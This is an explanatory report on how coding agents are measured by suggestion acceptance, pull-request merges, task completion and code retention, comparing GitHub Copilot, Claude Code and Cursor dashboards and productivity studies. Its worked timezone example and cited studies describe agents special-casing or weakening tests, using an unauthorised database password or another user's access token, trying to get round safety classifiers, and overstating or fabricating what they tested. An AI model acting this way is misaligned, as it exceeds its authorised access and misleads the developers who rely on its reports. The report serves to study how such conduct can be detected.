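# Suggestion acceptance, pull-request merge and task completion rates as success signals for coding agents

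## How coding agents finish a task, and which ways of finishing are objectionable

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a programming task stated in ordinary language, reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands, and stops when it treats the work as done. Makers and buyers of these tools judge them largely by counts that the software already collects: how many suggestions users accept, how much of the code remains some weeks later, how many proposed changes a team merges, and how many tasks are marked done. These counts come from real work, but each records an outcome, and an agent can reach a good outcome through steps its user would never have agreed to. How many of those steps the counts can detect depends on the stage of the work at which each count is taken and on what the steps leave behind.

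### From a completed line to a pull request

In inline completion, the simplest form of assistance, the tool shows a few words or lines of code ahead of the programmer's cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. The tool sends its maker telemetry, a record of each such event ("suggestion shown", "suggestion accepted"). In chat, the programmer asks for something in a side panel, reads the larger block of code that comes back, and copies it into a file. In both cases, a person accepts the code in a separate step.

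An agent inside the editor mostly removes the step of accepting a suggestion. It plans, writes changes directly into several files, runs a command, and edits again. *Lines of Code metrics*, part of GitHub's Copilot documentation, explains that such an agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, so GitHub counts its edits separately from suggestions. The user can still undo the edits, but there may be no single moment when the user approved them.

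According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary environment, where it reads the code, makes changes, and runs tests and linters (programs that check for common mistakes). It works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and can open one pull request per task. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, with a description, that someone can review before the changes are merged into the main code. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* contrasts cloud agents with agents in the editor, which need the user's active participation throughout the session.

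The two settings also keep different records of the work. In an editor session, GitHub warns, decisions are "untracked and lost to time unless committed". The cloud agent keeps a fuller record, with commits that go to a draft pull request and session logs in which the user can follow each step, according to GitHub's announcement. A reviewer normally reads the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. The full course of actions the agent took is in the logs, if it is recorded at all.

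An agent's last edit goes through several checks before it reaches the people who use the software. A test runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and fails if the result differs from the one the test's author specified. A continuous integration service runs the tests and other automated checks whenever someone proposes a change. In review, a colleague reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. A merge joins the change to the main code, and a revert is a later change that undoes it. The four signals come at different points in this process.

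| Signal | When | Who or what decides | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | While the code is still in the editor | The user | Suggestions or edits shown |
| Task completion rate | When the run stops, or later | The agent, a set of tests, or the user | Tasks started |
| Merge rate | Usually after automated checks and review | Whoever may merge into the main code | Pull requests opened, or pull requests decided |
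| Retention | A stated time after acceptance or merge | A program that compares old and new code | Code accepted or merged |

Completion is the loosest of these signals because "done" can mean several things. In *FrogNano*, a report on training a small coding agent, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) end a run when the agent replies without calling a tool. They score the run only on whether the final code passes every grading test, giving it 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The tests include some that failed before the fix and some that already passed. In a product with no grading tests, the agent's own statement that it has finished may be the only evidence of completion. Merge counts have a different gap, because a change that a team merges and then reverts the next day still counts as merged, and only a retention figure would drop.

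### One task, five endings

Suppose a shop in New York runs a nightly job that exports the day's orders to a file for its accountants. One test creates an order at 11.30 pm on 31 March and checks that it appears in the file for 31 March. The test fails because the job reads times in UTC, where it is already 3.30 am on 1 April. A developer asks an agent to fix the export. The task could end in any of five ways, and the test passes in all of them.

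1. The proper fix. The job converts every order's time to New York time, with allowance for summer and winter time, before it picks a day.
2. The special-cased fix. New code recognises the order that the test creates and returns 31 March. Real late orders still go into the wrong file.
3. The loosened test. The agent leaves the job alone and edits the test so that either date passes.
4. The found-credential fix. The agent is unsure how the shop stores its times. It comes across a database password that nobody gave it for this task, reads live customer records with it, learns the answer, and writes exactly the code of the proper fix.
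5. The overclaimed fix. The agent subtracts four hours from every time. That is right for 31 March and for the summer, but in winter New York is five hours behind UTC, and orders from the last hour before midnight slip into the next day again. The agent ran one test. It reports that it ran the full suite and checked dates across the year.

A way of finishing a task is objectionable if the person who set the task would have refused it had they seen it. The developer would have accepted the proper fix and, on any ordinary reading of the request, refused the other four. The found-credential fix is the awkward case because nothing is wrong with its code.

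Because the definition depends on the particular person and task, the same act can be fine in one setting and objectionable in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how researchers usually build test environments for coding agents. They take a bug that a public project has already fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, and grade the agent with tests that the real fix passes. An agent that retrieves the published fix from the environment has cheated, because the test was meant to show whether it could work out the fix by reasoning. In ordinary work, a developer would probably be pleased to find that someone else had already fixed the bug.

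### Where each route leaves its trace

Some objectionable ways of finishing a task are visible in the diff. These include the special-cased fix and the loosened test, which researchers usually classify as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines it more narrowly for code, as an edit whose purpose is to pass the tests "by means other than a correct general implementation". *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, adds the swallowed error, where the code catches every possible failure and relabels it as the one error the test checks for, so the test passes while unrelated faults are mislabelled. *TestJack* also checks for special-casing by changing the input slightly and running the code again.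 In the export job, changing an order from 11.30 to 11.31 might be enough to reveal it.

Agents seem much more likely to use these hacks when no honest solution is within reach. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.6 model for the February 2026 system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model. On coding problems that had led earlier models to hack, Anthropic's classifier found no hacking. On problems that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, the model hacked 50% of the time, and 23% of the time when the prompt told it to report an unreasonable task and not to hard-code. Real tasks are rarely impossible by design, so neither figure estimates how often agents hack in everyday work. But a mistaken or contradictory test in a real project would put an agent in much the same position.

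Other routes leave a trace only in the run. The found-credential fix produces exactly the same diff as the proper fix, so a reviewer can't tell them apart from the diff alone. Anthropic reports a real case of this kind from internal use of Opus 4.6. A member of staff asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub, for which it had no login. The model searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to another user, and used it to make the pull request.

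*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this sort of conduct exactly. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something in the environment or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. The clause about reading matters for the export job, where the agent changes nothing in the customer database. The paper assesses overeagerness separately from task completion, so a run can pass on one and fail on the other. In its running example, a user asks the agent to tidy a small folder, and the agent deletes the junk files along with the only copy of the production passwords.

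The word "implicitly" matters in that definition because users seldom list what is off limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped the permitted scope when Qu and colleagues spelled it out in the prompt, but it did in 17.1% of runs when they removed that text from otherwise identical prompts. They built traps into their scenarios, so the results show how agents respond to temptation but are a poor guide to how often it arises. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives a much lower figure for actual use. Monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is presumably one model response, and a long task can involve hundreds, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher. According to Anthropic, the attempts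 were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some goal of the model's own. Anthropic's analysis of the internal workings of another model, Mythos 5, indicates that the model is aware that such actions are transgressive while it takes them, so ignorance does not always explain them.

The same gap exists in benchmarks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways an agent can satisfy a checker without doing the intended debugging, such as searching for the exact issue title or for the pull request that fixed the issue. The resulting code may be perfectly good, but it is not the agent's own work, and only the record of the run would show this.

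The third thing to check is the agent's report, which includes its closing message and the commit messages and pull-request description that a reviewer will read. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, uses the term "overselling" for reports that would give a user who read only the agent's prose too positive an impression, even though accurate information was available in the agent's own outputs. The overclaimed fix is one example. In a stranger case from the study, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, but the agent still wrote a list of the user's "decisions" and committed it to the project. Severe overselling, meaning blatant conduct or serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of sessions in the study's public dataset. One language model judged the sessions and a different model challenged each severe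 verdict, so the figure is probably more reliable for clear cases than for borderline ones.

Last, an agent can leave part of the task undone. If it never wrote the winter-time rule, the diff won't show the omission, and a reader has to compare the diff with the original task to notice. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this behaviour based on its author's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 quite consistently failed to do everything and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip tricky parts whose completion is hard to check. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks. He expects much less of this problem in ordinary software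 work under close supervision, and he found Opus 4.6 significantly better.

One way of finishing a task can leave more than one of these traces. The overclaimed fix, for example, leaves both a false report and incomplete work, and which of them a reviewer notices first is largely luck.

### Ordinary bad code

Agents often produce bad code honestly. Suppose an agent subtracts four hours from every time, as in the overclaimed fix, but writes in the pull request that the change handles only summer time and that winter dates are untested. The code is just as wrong in December, and the developer may well send it back, but the agent hasn't misled her and she knows what is missing. Whether a route is objectionable depends on what the agent did or said on the way, not on the quality of the code.

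*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does not count it as severe when an agent misreads a test summary and honestly believes that the tests passed. It does treat a result with no source anywhere in the session as fabrication. Editing a test can also be legitimate. If the shop's test had contained the wrong date by mistake, correcting it would have been part of the job. The study judges an edit by whether the test can still catch the fault it was meant to catch, and a test that passes on either date no longer can.

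It is sometimes unclear how far an agent was unable to do the work and how far it was cutting corners. Even Redwood Research's essay, which is very critical of current models, acknowledges this for many of its examples. A developer deciding whether to trust the export job needs to know that the winter dates are wrong and that the tests she was told about never ran, but she does not need to know which explanation applies.

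## What the dashboards record

GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor publish definitions of the figures they report to paying customers of their coding tools. Managers can see these figures as charts on a dashboard or use their own programs to fetch them through an API. It is easy to read too much into short chart labels such as "accept rate", so it helps to read the definitions closely. The definitions also change often. Unless otherwise dated, the GitHub Copilot definitions below are from September 2026, and the Claude Code and Cursor definitions are from autumn 2026.

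### Copilot: acceptances and lines

GitHub counts a Copilot acceptance whenever someone uses a built-in control to apply code to a file, insert it at the cursor or into the terminal, or copy it with the Copy button. Copying the same code with Ctrl+C doesn't count. The total therefore includes a snippet that a developer copied with the button to ask a colleague what is wrong with it, but omits one that a developer selected by hand, copied with Ctrl+C and pasted into the project.

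If one prompt produces four blocks of code, GitHub records four generations. A developer who applies only the block she needed is counted as accepting one generation out of four, although she may be fully satisfied. The acceptance rate on the main dashboard avoids this problem because it covers only inline completions, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion as a single item.

Neither version includes agent edits, because GitHub records them separately under the label `agent_edit`. A sample record of agent edits in GitHub's documentation (July 2026) lists 345 generations, no acceptances, 2,342 lines added and 947 deleted. The acceptance count is zero because there was no act of acceptance to record, so it doesn't mean that the user disliked the code.

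GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* (April 2026) recommends trends in the acceptance rate as a way to answer the question "Do developers trust Copilot's output?" That may be reasonable for completions, where acceptance seems to carry some information about value. But if a team has moved most of its work to agent mode, its acceptance rate describes only the small part it still does outside that mode. GitHub does advise readers to look for patterns across several metrics rather than rely on one number.

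The line counts do include agents' work. "Lines added" combines accepted completions, code blocks that users applied from chat, and agent edits. "Lines deleted" currently counts only lines that an agent removed, whoever wrote them. It doesn't show how much AI code people discarded, because it stays the same when a developer deletes the agent's work by hand.

Both counts also include every intermediate edit. If an agent writes a 50-line function and then replaces it twice, it has added 150 lines and deleted 100, but the project has grown by only 50. Swarmia's *Cursor usage metrics* (September 2025), a help page from a company that sells engineering analytics, similarly notes that an engineer using Cursor could accept 200 generated lines while producing a ten-line pull request.

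### Copilot: pull requests and time to merge

GitHub added the pull-request figures in stages. In December 2025, it announced the first version, which counted only pull requests created and reviewed (*Enterprise-level pull request activity now included in Copilot Usage Metrics*, 2025). It added merges on 19 February 2026 (*Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics*). Since July, it has also reported the figures for each repository.

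The main figures for the cloud agent are now the number of pull requests it created that day, the number of its pull requests merged that day, and the median number of minutes from creation to merge. They don't include a merge rate, so a customer has to calculate one by dividing merges by creations, and on any one day the two numbers describe different pull requests. If the agent opens ten on Monday and the team merges six from the previous week, Monday's ratio is 60%, but nobody has yet decided on any of Monday's ten. The mismatch is smaller over a 28-day report, but it doesn't disappear.

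There is also no count of pull requests closed without merging, so a customer can calculate merges as a share of pull requests opened but not as a share of those merged or closed. The resulting rate can't distinguish an agent whose work was rejected from one whose work is still waiting for a decision.

Median time to merge covers only merged pull requests. GitHub uses a median so that a few unusually slow ones do not distort the figure. If three pull requests take 5, 40 and 3,000 minutes, for example, the median is 40. A low median could mean that the changes were small and clearly right, or that nobody read them. The time to first review and the number of review rounds would help a little in distinguishing these cases, but GitHub reports them for groups of users sorted by which Copilot features they use, not for the cloud agent's own pull requests.

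GitHub uses the same groups in a chart it calls the adoption multiplier. The chart compares "engaged" with "passive" users on pull requests merged per month and time to merge, and GitHub presents the difference as the relative impact of deeper adoption. The comparison can't establish that adoption caused the difference, because people who merge a lot of code may be the ones who try new tools. According to GitHub's notes, the passive group can also include someone who uses Copilot chat every day but never lets it edit a file.

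### Copilot: review suggestions by type

The figures that come closest to measuring code quality are for a different product, Copilot code review, which comments on particular lines of a pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026), since 8 May 2026 customers can see how many of its suggestions concerned each type of problem, such as security or the risk of a bug, and how many a developer applied.

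This breakdown doesn't quite let a buyer check the coding agent's work, for example by counting the security problems in its pull requests. Copilot assigns the type itself when it posts a comment, so the security count omits problems that Copilot missed or misfiled, as well as concerns that human colleagues raised. The totals also combine all the pull requests that Copilot reviewed, without separating those that an agent wrote. An applied suggestion is some evidence that the advice was good, since a developer acted on it, but a month with no security suggestions could result from clean code or from Copilot missing problems.

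### Claude Code: accepted edits

Acceptance in Claude Code is closer to the older sense of the term, because the user can accept or reject a proposed change to a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* (June 2026) defines the acceptance rate as accepted proposals divided by accepted plus rejected ones. In its example, 45 accepted edits and 5 rejected ones give a rate of 90%.

According to Anthropic, the dashboard's accept rate covers three tools that change files: Edit, Write and NotebookEdit. It does not cover Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, so allowing or refusing a risky command does not affect the rate.

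Not every "accept" comes from a person looking at an edit. In a separate, more detailed data export, Anthropic labels each decision on an edit with its source, which may be the user, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point). The dashboard shows a single percentage that doesn't separate these sources, so a team that lets Claude Code edit files without asking could presumably have an accept rate near 100% even if nobody looked at the edits.

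"Lines of code accepted" counts the lines users accepted during their sessions and "does not track subsequent deletions". If a developer accepts 300 lines and later deletes them all, the metric still counts 300. Anthropic stated this limit as early as July 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* (August 2026) suggests using the acceptance rate to see whether teams find the suggestions valuable, and recommends more training in prompting if the rate is lower than expected. But a low rate could also mean the suggestions are bad and developers are reading them carefully. The same page describes a "Value" tab that shows an estimated productivity lift and annual value. Customers can change the assumptions behind these estimates, so they are more like calculations than measurements.

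### Claude Code: which merged code counts as assisted

A second group of Claude Code figures, in public beta, covers merged code. If a customer connects its GitHub organisation, Anthropic tries to identify which merged lines came from Claude Code.

1. When a team merges a pull request, Anthropic takes the lines that it added.
2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
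3. It normalises the lines on both sides. It trims spaces at the ends, collapses repeated spaces, makes quotation marks uniform, and turns everything into lower case.
4. It compares the merged lines with what Claude Code wrote, using several matching strategies. Code that developers rewrote so heavily that it differs by more than 20% does not count as Claude Code's.
5. It counts the matched lines, leaving out blank lines, lines that hold only brackets or trivial punctuation, and lines of three characters or fewer.

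The comparison excludes files that Anthropic treats as automatically generated, including lock files (lists of the exact versions of other software that a project uses), build output, and test fixtures (snapshots, cassettes and mock data). It also excludes lines of more than 1,000 characters.

A pull request counts as assisted if it has even one matched line, and it is labeled that way on GitHub. Anthropic calls the figures "deliberately conservative" and an underestimate of Claude Code's real impact. That is fair for the line counts, since the matching discards a good deal. It is harder to accept for the share of pull requests with Claude Code, because a 500-line pull request counts in full even if a human wrote all but one line.

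Because of the time window, changes that people argue about for weeks are the most likely to drop out of the assisted group. This skews the group towards work that went through quickly. Suppose the shop's developer runs Claude Code on the export job on 3 April. If the team merges the change on 20 April, its lines match the session. If the change sits in review until 27 April, the session is too old and the same lines count as ordinary human code.

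The 20% limit hides repairs in a similar way. If Claude Code writes 100 lines and the developer has to rewrite 60 of them almost completely, the dashboard shows 40 assisted lines and 60 others, but not that the 60 replaced lines Claude Code wrote. A customer therefore can't tell from the dashboard how much cleaning up the agent's work needs.

The exclusion of test fixtures matters most for this report. A snapshot is a stored copy of the output that a test expects, and the test fails if the program's output no longer matches it. An agent can make a failing snapshot test pass by replacing the stored copy with the program's new output. Sometimes this is right, for instance after a deliberate change to the output, and sometimes it is another form of the loosened test from the running example. In both cases, the matching ignores the edited file. Ordinary test code is not excluded, so a loosened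 assertion there would count as an assisted line. A deleted assertion would not count, because the first step takes only added lines.

### Cursor and other tools

Cursor's *Usage Analytics* reports how much code its agent suggested and how much of that code the user accepted. GitHub has no acceptance figure for agent edits. For Tab, its inline completion, Cursor counts each suggestion once, however many lines it contains.

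Cursor also reports the AI share of committed code. It stores a signature of every line that Tab or the agent suggests. When the same author later commits code, Cursor checks the committed lines against these signatures on the author's own computer and counts any line without a match as "Other". Unlike Anthropic's method, this covers deleted lines as well as added ones. It is more fragile, though, because an automatic code formatter can break the match, so a team's AI share might fall in the week it adopts one. The per-commit data in Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* (September 2026) also shows whether each commit is on the project's primary branch.

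These two matching methods are the closest any of the three vendors comes to measuring retention. Cursor's shows which suggested code survived until the commit, and Anthropic's shows which survived until the merge. Neither measures how much of that code remains a month later.

For cloud agents, Cursor counts pull requests opened and merged, much as GitHub does. It also sorts agent sessions by type of work (such as bug fixing, refactoring or testing), task complexity, and how specific the prompt was. The default categories describe the task but not how the agent did it. Enterprise customers can add their own categories, and could in principle add one for whether the agent weakened a test.

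OpenAI's Codex appears in GitHub's usage data when a team runs it as an agent app inside GitHub. GitHub added data for partner agents, including Codex and Claude, in August (*Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*, 2026). The data count the jobs that users start and, at the organisation level, sessions. Each Codex job adds one to the count, whether or not it achieves anything.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, defines acceptance rate (September 2026) as accepted suggestions out of all generated lines of code, and describes it as an indication of quality, relevance and trust. So an "acceptance rate" may refer to inline suggestions in Copilot, proposed file edits in Claude Code, or generated lines at JetBrains. The 90% in Anthropic's example can't sensibly be compared with a Copilot figure, and the differences a buyer sees between vendors' rates mostly reflect what each vendor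 counts.

Even one vendor's figures can stop being comparable over time. Until July 2026, GitHub's reports always showed zero suggested lines for Copilot's command-line tool, according to its *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports*. The update that fixed this also stopped GitHub from counting one edit twice, as both a suggestion and an acceptance. Later that month, GitHub (2026) extended its breakdowns by feature, model and language to include the separate Copilot app. A customer who saw suggested lines jump that summer may have been seeing a change in telemetry rather than in how its developers worked.

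### The five endings as logged events

The export job from the previous section shows how much we can learn from these fields about how an agent finished. Suppose the developer gives the task to three agents in turn: Copilot's agent in the editor, Copilot's cloud agent, and Claude Code. She accepts whatever each agent produces and merges every pull request 40 minutes after it opens. Claude Code makes its change in a single edit. The line counts are invented but realistic for a fix like this.

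| Ending | Copilot in the editor: acceptances | Copilot in the editor: lines added / deleted | Copilot cloud agent: pull requests created / merged | Copilot cloud agent: minutes to merge | Claude Code: edits accepted / rejected | Claude Code: assisted pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 40 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| Special-cased fix | 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 40 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
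| Loosened test | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 40 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| Found-credential fix | 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 40 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| Overclaimed fix | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 40 | 1 / 0 | 1 |

The five rows differ only in their line counts. The proper fix and the found-credential fix will always match in every column because their code is identical. The loosened test and the overclaimed fix also match here, but only because each happens to replace one line. The special-cased fix is the only one with two lines added and none deleted, but many honest fixes also add two lines, so nobody could infer from "2 / 0" that the export now recognises the test's order.

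The table assumes that the developer approves every change. If she spots the special case and closes the cloud agent's pull request, the entry becomes one created and none merged, the same as for a good pull request that nobody has read yet. If she rejects the edit in Claude Code, the entry becomes one rejection, with no reason attached. These signals would be informative over thousands of tasks, but they depend on her noticing the problem first.

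Copilot code review could also distinguish some of the rows. If it flagged the special case, the count of bug-risk suggestions might go up by one. It could not flag the problem with the found-credential fix if it worked from the diff. A careful reviewer might ask about winter time in the overclaimed fix, but no field shows whether the agent's statement about its tests matches the tests it ran.

The record is worse if the expected date is stored in a snapshot file and the agent changes only that file. Claude Code's matching then finds no eligible line, so the dashboard excludes the pull request from the assisted count and records the agent's loosened test as work done without Claude Code.

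### Fields that are missing

Four kinds of information would help distinguish these endings, or at least catch them later: whether someone reverted the change, whether it altered tests, what commands the agent ran, and which other systems it reached. All three vendors' ordinary reporting has large gaps in each.

| Information | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | No field | No field | No field |
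| Changes to tests | No field | No field; the matching skips snapshots and mock data | Agent edits by file extension only |
| Commands the agent ran | No field; only totals of requests and prompts | No field | No field |
| Systems the agent reached | No field | Counts of connector use, in a separate API | Counts of connector use, in a separate API |

The gap on reverts can inflate merge counts. Teams often undo a change by opening and merging another pull request, and GitHub counts both the original and the revert in its total of merged pull requests. If the cloud agent wrote both, they also both count toward its own total, so it looks more productive that month than if it had made neither change.

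Cursor's grouping by file extension can separate out changes to tests only where test files have their own extension, and in most languages they don't. An edit to a Python test and an edit to the Python export job would both appear under ".py".

Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Analytics API reference guide* (May 2026) documents the connector counts for Claude Code. A connector is a prepared link between Claude and another service, such as Atlassian's project-tracking software. The API gives how many people used each connector and how many remote Claude Code sessions involved it. A company could see that Claude Code had used the Atlassian connector in 30 sessions, but not what it read or changed there. Cursor's Analytics API gives daily usage counts of the same kind. The found-credential fix would not appear even as a connector count if the agent logged in to the database with a shell command,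 because no connector was involved.

None of the three dashboards records completed tasks. Copilot and Claude Code count sessions, and Cursor counts cloud agents started, so a task completion rate a vendor quotes won't have come from these dashboards.

Claude Code's separate export, which uses a common monitoring standard called OpenTelemetry, can record some of this in more detail, including the text of the shell commands the agent runs. The customer has to turn on both the export and the logging of tool details, since Anthropic leaves them off by default.

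## The case for counting accepted suggestions

The developer who is about to use a suggested piece of code is usually the best person to judge it. She knows what she is trying to build, how the rest of the project works, and what her colleagues will tolerate, and tests capture little of this. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes almost no effort, because she can just keep typing. When she accepts a suggestion, the tool's maker learns within seconds what an informed person thought of it during real work.

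Makers also see users accept or reject a very large number of suggestions. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,047 GitHub Copilot users. Based on the paper's averages, they saw about 3.8 million suggestions in four weeks and accepted about a million. With that many decisions, a maker that gives a new model to half its users can detect even a small improvement. It can also train on users' responses, as Cursor does.

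Tests on prepared examples can be a poor guide to how a tool does in practice. Ziegler and colleagues cite IntelliCode, an earlier completion tool, whose top five suggestions included the right method 90% of the time on prepared examples but only 70% of the time with real users.

Users of inline completion can also see whether the tool took an objectionable route, because the suggestion on the screen is everything it did. It ran no commands, opened no database and made no claims about tests. If Copilot offers the shop's developer a line that checks for the test's order and returns 31 March, she can see what is wrong with it before she accepts.

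### GitHub's 2022 study

Most of the evidence for acceptance rate as a measure of value goes back to one study by Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub. They wanted to know which of the events Copilot logs best reflects how productive developers feel. They emailed 17,420 people who were using the free technical preview for everyday programming and had agreed to receive messages. Between 10 February and 6 March 2022, they received 2,047 responses (just under 12%) that they could match to the respondents' usage data from the four weeks up to 12 February.

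Respondents rated twelve statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the others covered topics such as frustration, concentration, speed and code quality. The answers correlated highly with each other, so the researchers averaged them into a single productivity score, which was based on these self-reports and not on timed work.

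On the usage side, the researchers measured the acceptance rate, as a share of the suggestions shown, and also persistence, on the reasoning that a wrong suggestion wastes time twice, once when the developer reads it and again when she deletes it. Copilot checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds to see whether it fell into either of two categories:

- *Unchanged* meant that the suggestion was still there exactly as accepted.
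- *Mostly unchanged* meant that its edit distance from the original was less than 33%. Edit distance is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

For example, if a developer accepts a 40-character line and replaces six characters to rename a variable, the line has changed by 15% and counts as mostly unchanged, but not as unchanged. If she deletes the line or rewrites most of it, it counts as neither. The persistence rate for each category was the number of suggestions in it divided by the number accepted.

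On average, users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the productivity score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. No other usage measure correlated more strongly with the score, and the persistence rates correlated much more weakly.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged, average share | Correlation with productivity score | Mostly unchanged, average share | Correlation with productivity score |
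|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 | 86% | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.04 |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 0.00 | 76% | 0.04 |

The average user changed more than half of the suggestions they accepted within ten minutes, and how often users did this was almost unrelated to how productive they felt. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who sensibly suggest that a rough suggestion a developer can work from may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Epoch AI's survey of workers in general offers some support, as it found no consistent relationship between how much people edited AI output and how much time they said it saved them.

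The finding has limits, however. When the researchers divided the number of suggestions that stayed mostly unchanged by the number shown, rather than the number accepted, the correlation was 0.23 at 30 seconds and still 0.22 at ten minutes. A count of suggestions that survive ten minutes is therefore nearly as good a predictor as a count of acceptances. Persistence seems to add little once we know what people accepted, at least over ten minutes. The study doesn't show whether code that lasts for months is better than code that doesn't.

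A correlation of 0.24 is also weak, since it means that one measure accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the other. Some of that 6% could arise because developers who like Copilot may both accept suggestions more readily and rate it higher.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that a developer with a faulty Tab key could accept 80% of suggestions without being any more productive. They recommend the acceptance rate for tasks such as comparing small changes to a model, and advise against using it as the only criterion of quality. That seems about right to me given their data, but people soon began using the measure more widely.

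### Accenture and Zoominfo

GitHub's *Research*, an account of Copilot at the consultancy Accenture, reports that developers accepted around 30% of suggestions and retained 88% of the characters that Copilot generated. GitHub doesn't state how long after acceptance it checked, and it measured what remained in the editor, which may differ from what the team merged.

The 88% of characters kept could describe the same behaviour as the much lower figure from Ziegler and colleagues, who found 46% of suggestions unchanged after ten minutes. A developer who renames one variable in every suggestion keeps nearly all the characters but leaves no suggestion unchanged.

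GitHub and Accenture also ran a randomised trial in which only some developers had Copilot. GitHub reports 8.69% more pull requests and an 84% increase in successful builds. The acceptance rate came from a separate analysis of adoption across the company, and GitHub doesn't report whether developers who accepted more suggestions had larger gains. The trial is some evidence that Copilot helped, but it doesn't show that the acceptance rate measures how much it helped.

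The data company Zoominfo gave Copilot to more than 400 developers. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, report that over 26 days in late 2024 these developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The paper's daily averages imply roughly 1.4 lines per accepted suggestion and more than 2.5 per rejected one. Either developers preferred short suggestions, or they often took only part of a long one. The 33% rate doesn't distinguish between the two, because Zoominfo counted partly accepted suggestions as fully accepted.

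The Zoominfo study does not independently confirm that acceptance tracks productivity. Bakal and colleagues chose the measure because GitHub recommended it, and GitHub based that recommendation on the 2022 study. Their other evidence is again developers' own impression of their speed. In a survey, 90% of respondents said that Copilot reduced the time their tasks took, with a median reduction of 20%.

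### Feeling faster and being faster

The main weakness in the case is that we don't know how far to trust that impression. The best-known test comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025.

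Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers recorded these times themselves, though the researchers could compare them with screen recordings. But recording the time spent on every task is much more reliable than estimating at the end how much time AI saved.

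The acceptance rate was a little under 44% for the 13 developers whose Cursor data Becker and colleagues could collect. I wouldn't read much into this being higher than the rates at Accenture and Zoominfo, because Cursor and Copilot count different things. Still, a manager who saw that figure and heard developers say they were working faster would have had no reason to suspect a slowdown.

The trial also showed that rejecting AI output can take much longer than dismissing a grey line of code ahead of the cursor. Developers often spent time reading, testing and modifying longer output before they rejected it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted everything and did it himself. An acceptance rate can count that hour as one rejection or a handful, but it doesn't measure the time lost. Accepting AI code could also create work, as 56% of the developers said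 they often had to make major changes to clean it up.

Becker and colleagues didn't test whether developers with higher acceptance rates were faster, and 13 people would hardly have been enough to do so. Acceptance rates may still track real as well as perceived productivity. But the 2022 study can't establish this, because it measured productivity by the kind of self-assessment that proved inaccurate in Becker and colleagues' study.

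The slowdown may be specific to the setting. These developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were large and had high standards, so there was probably less for AI to add. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey et al., 2024) found that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21% in a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers, although its confidence interval was wide too.

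The tools have also improved. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable because between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, so the first trial's 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of current tools.

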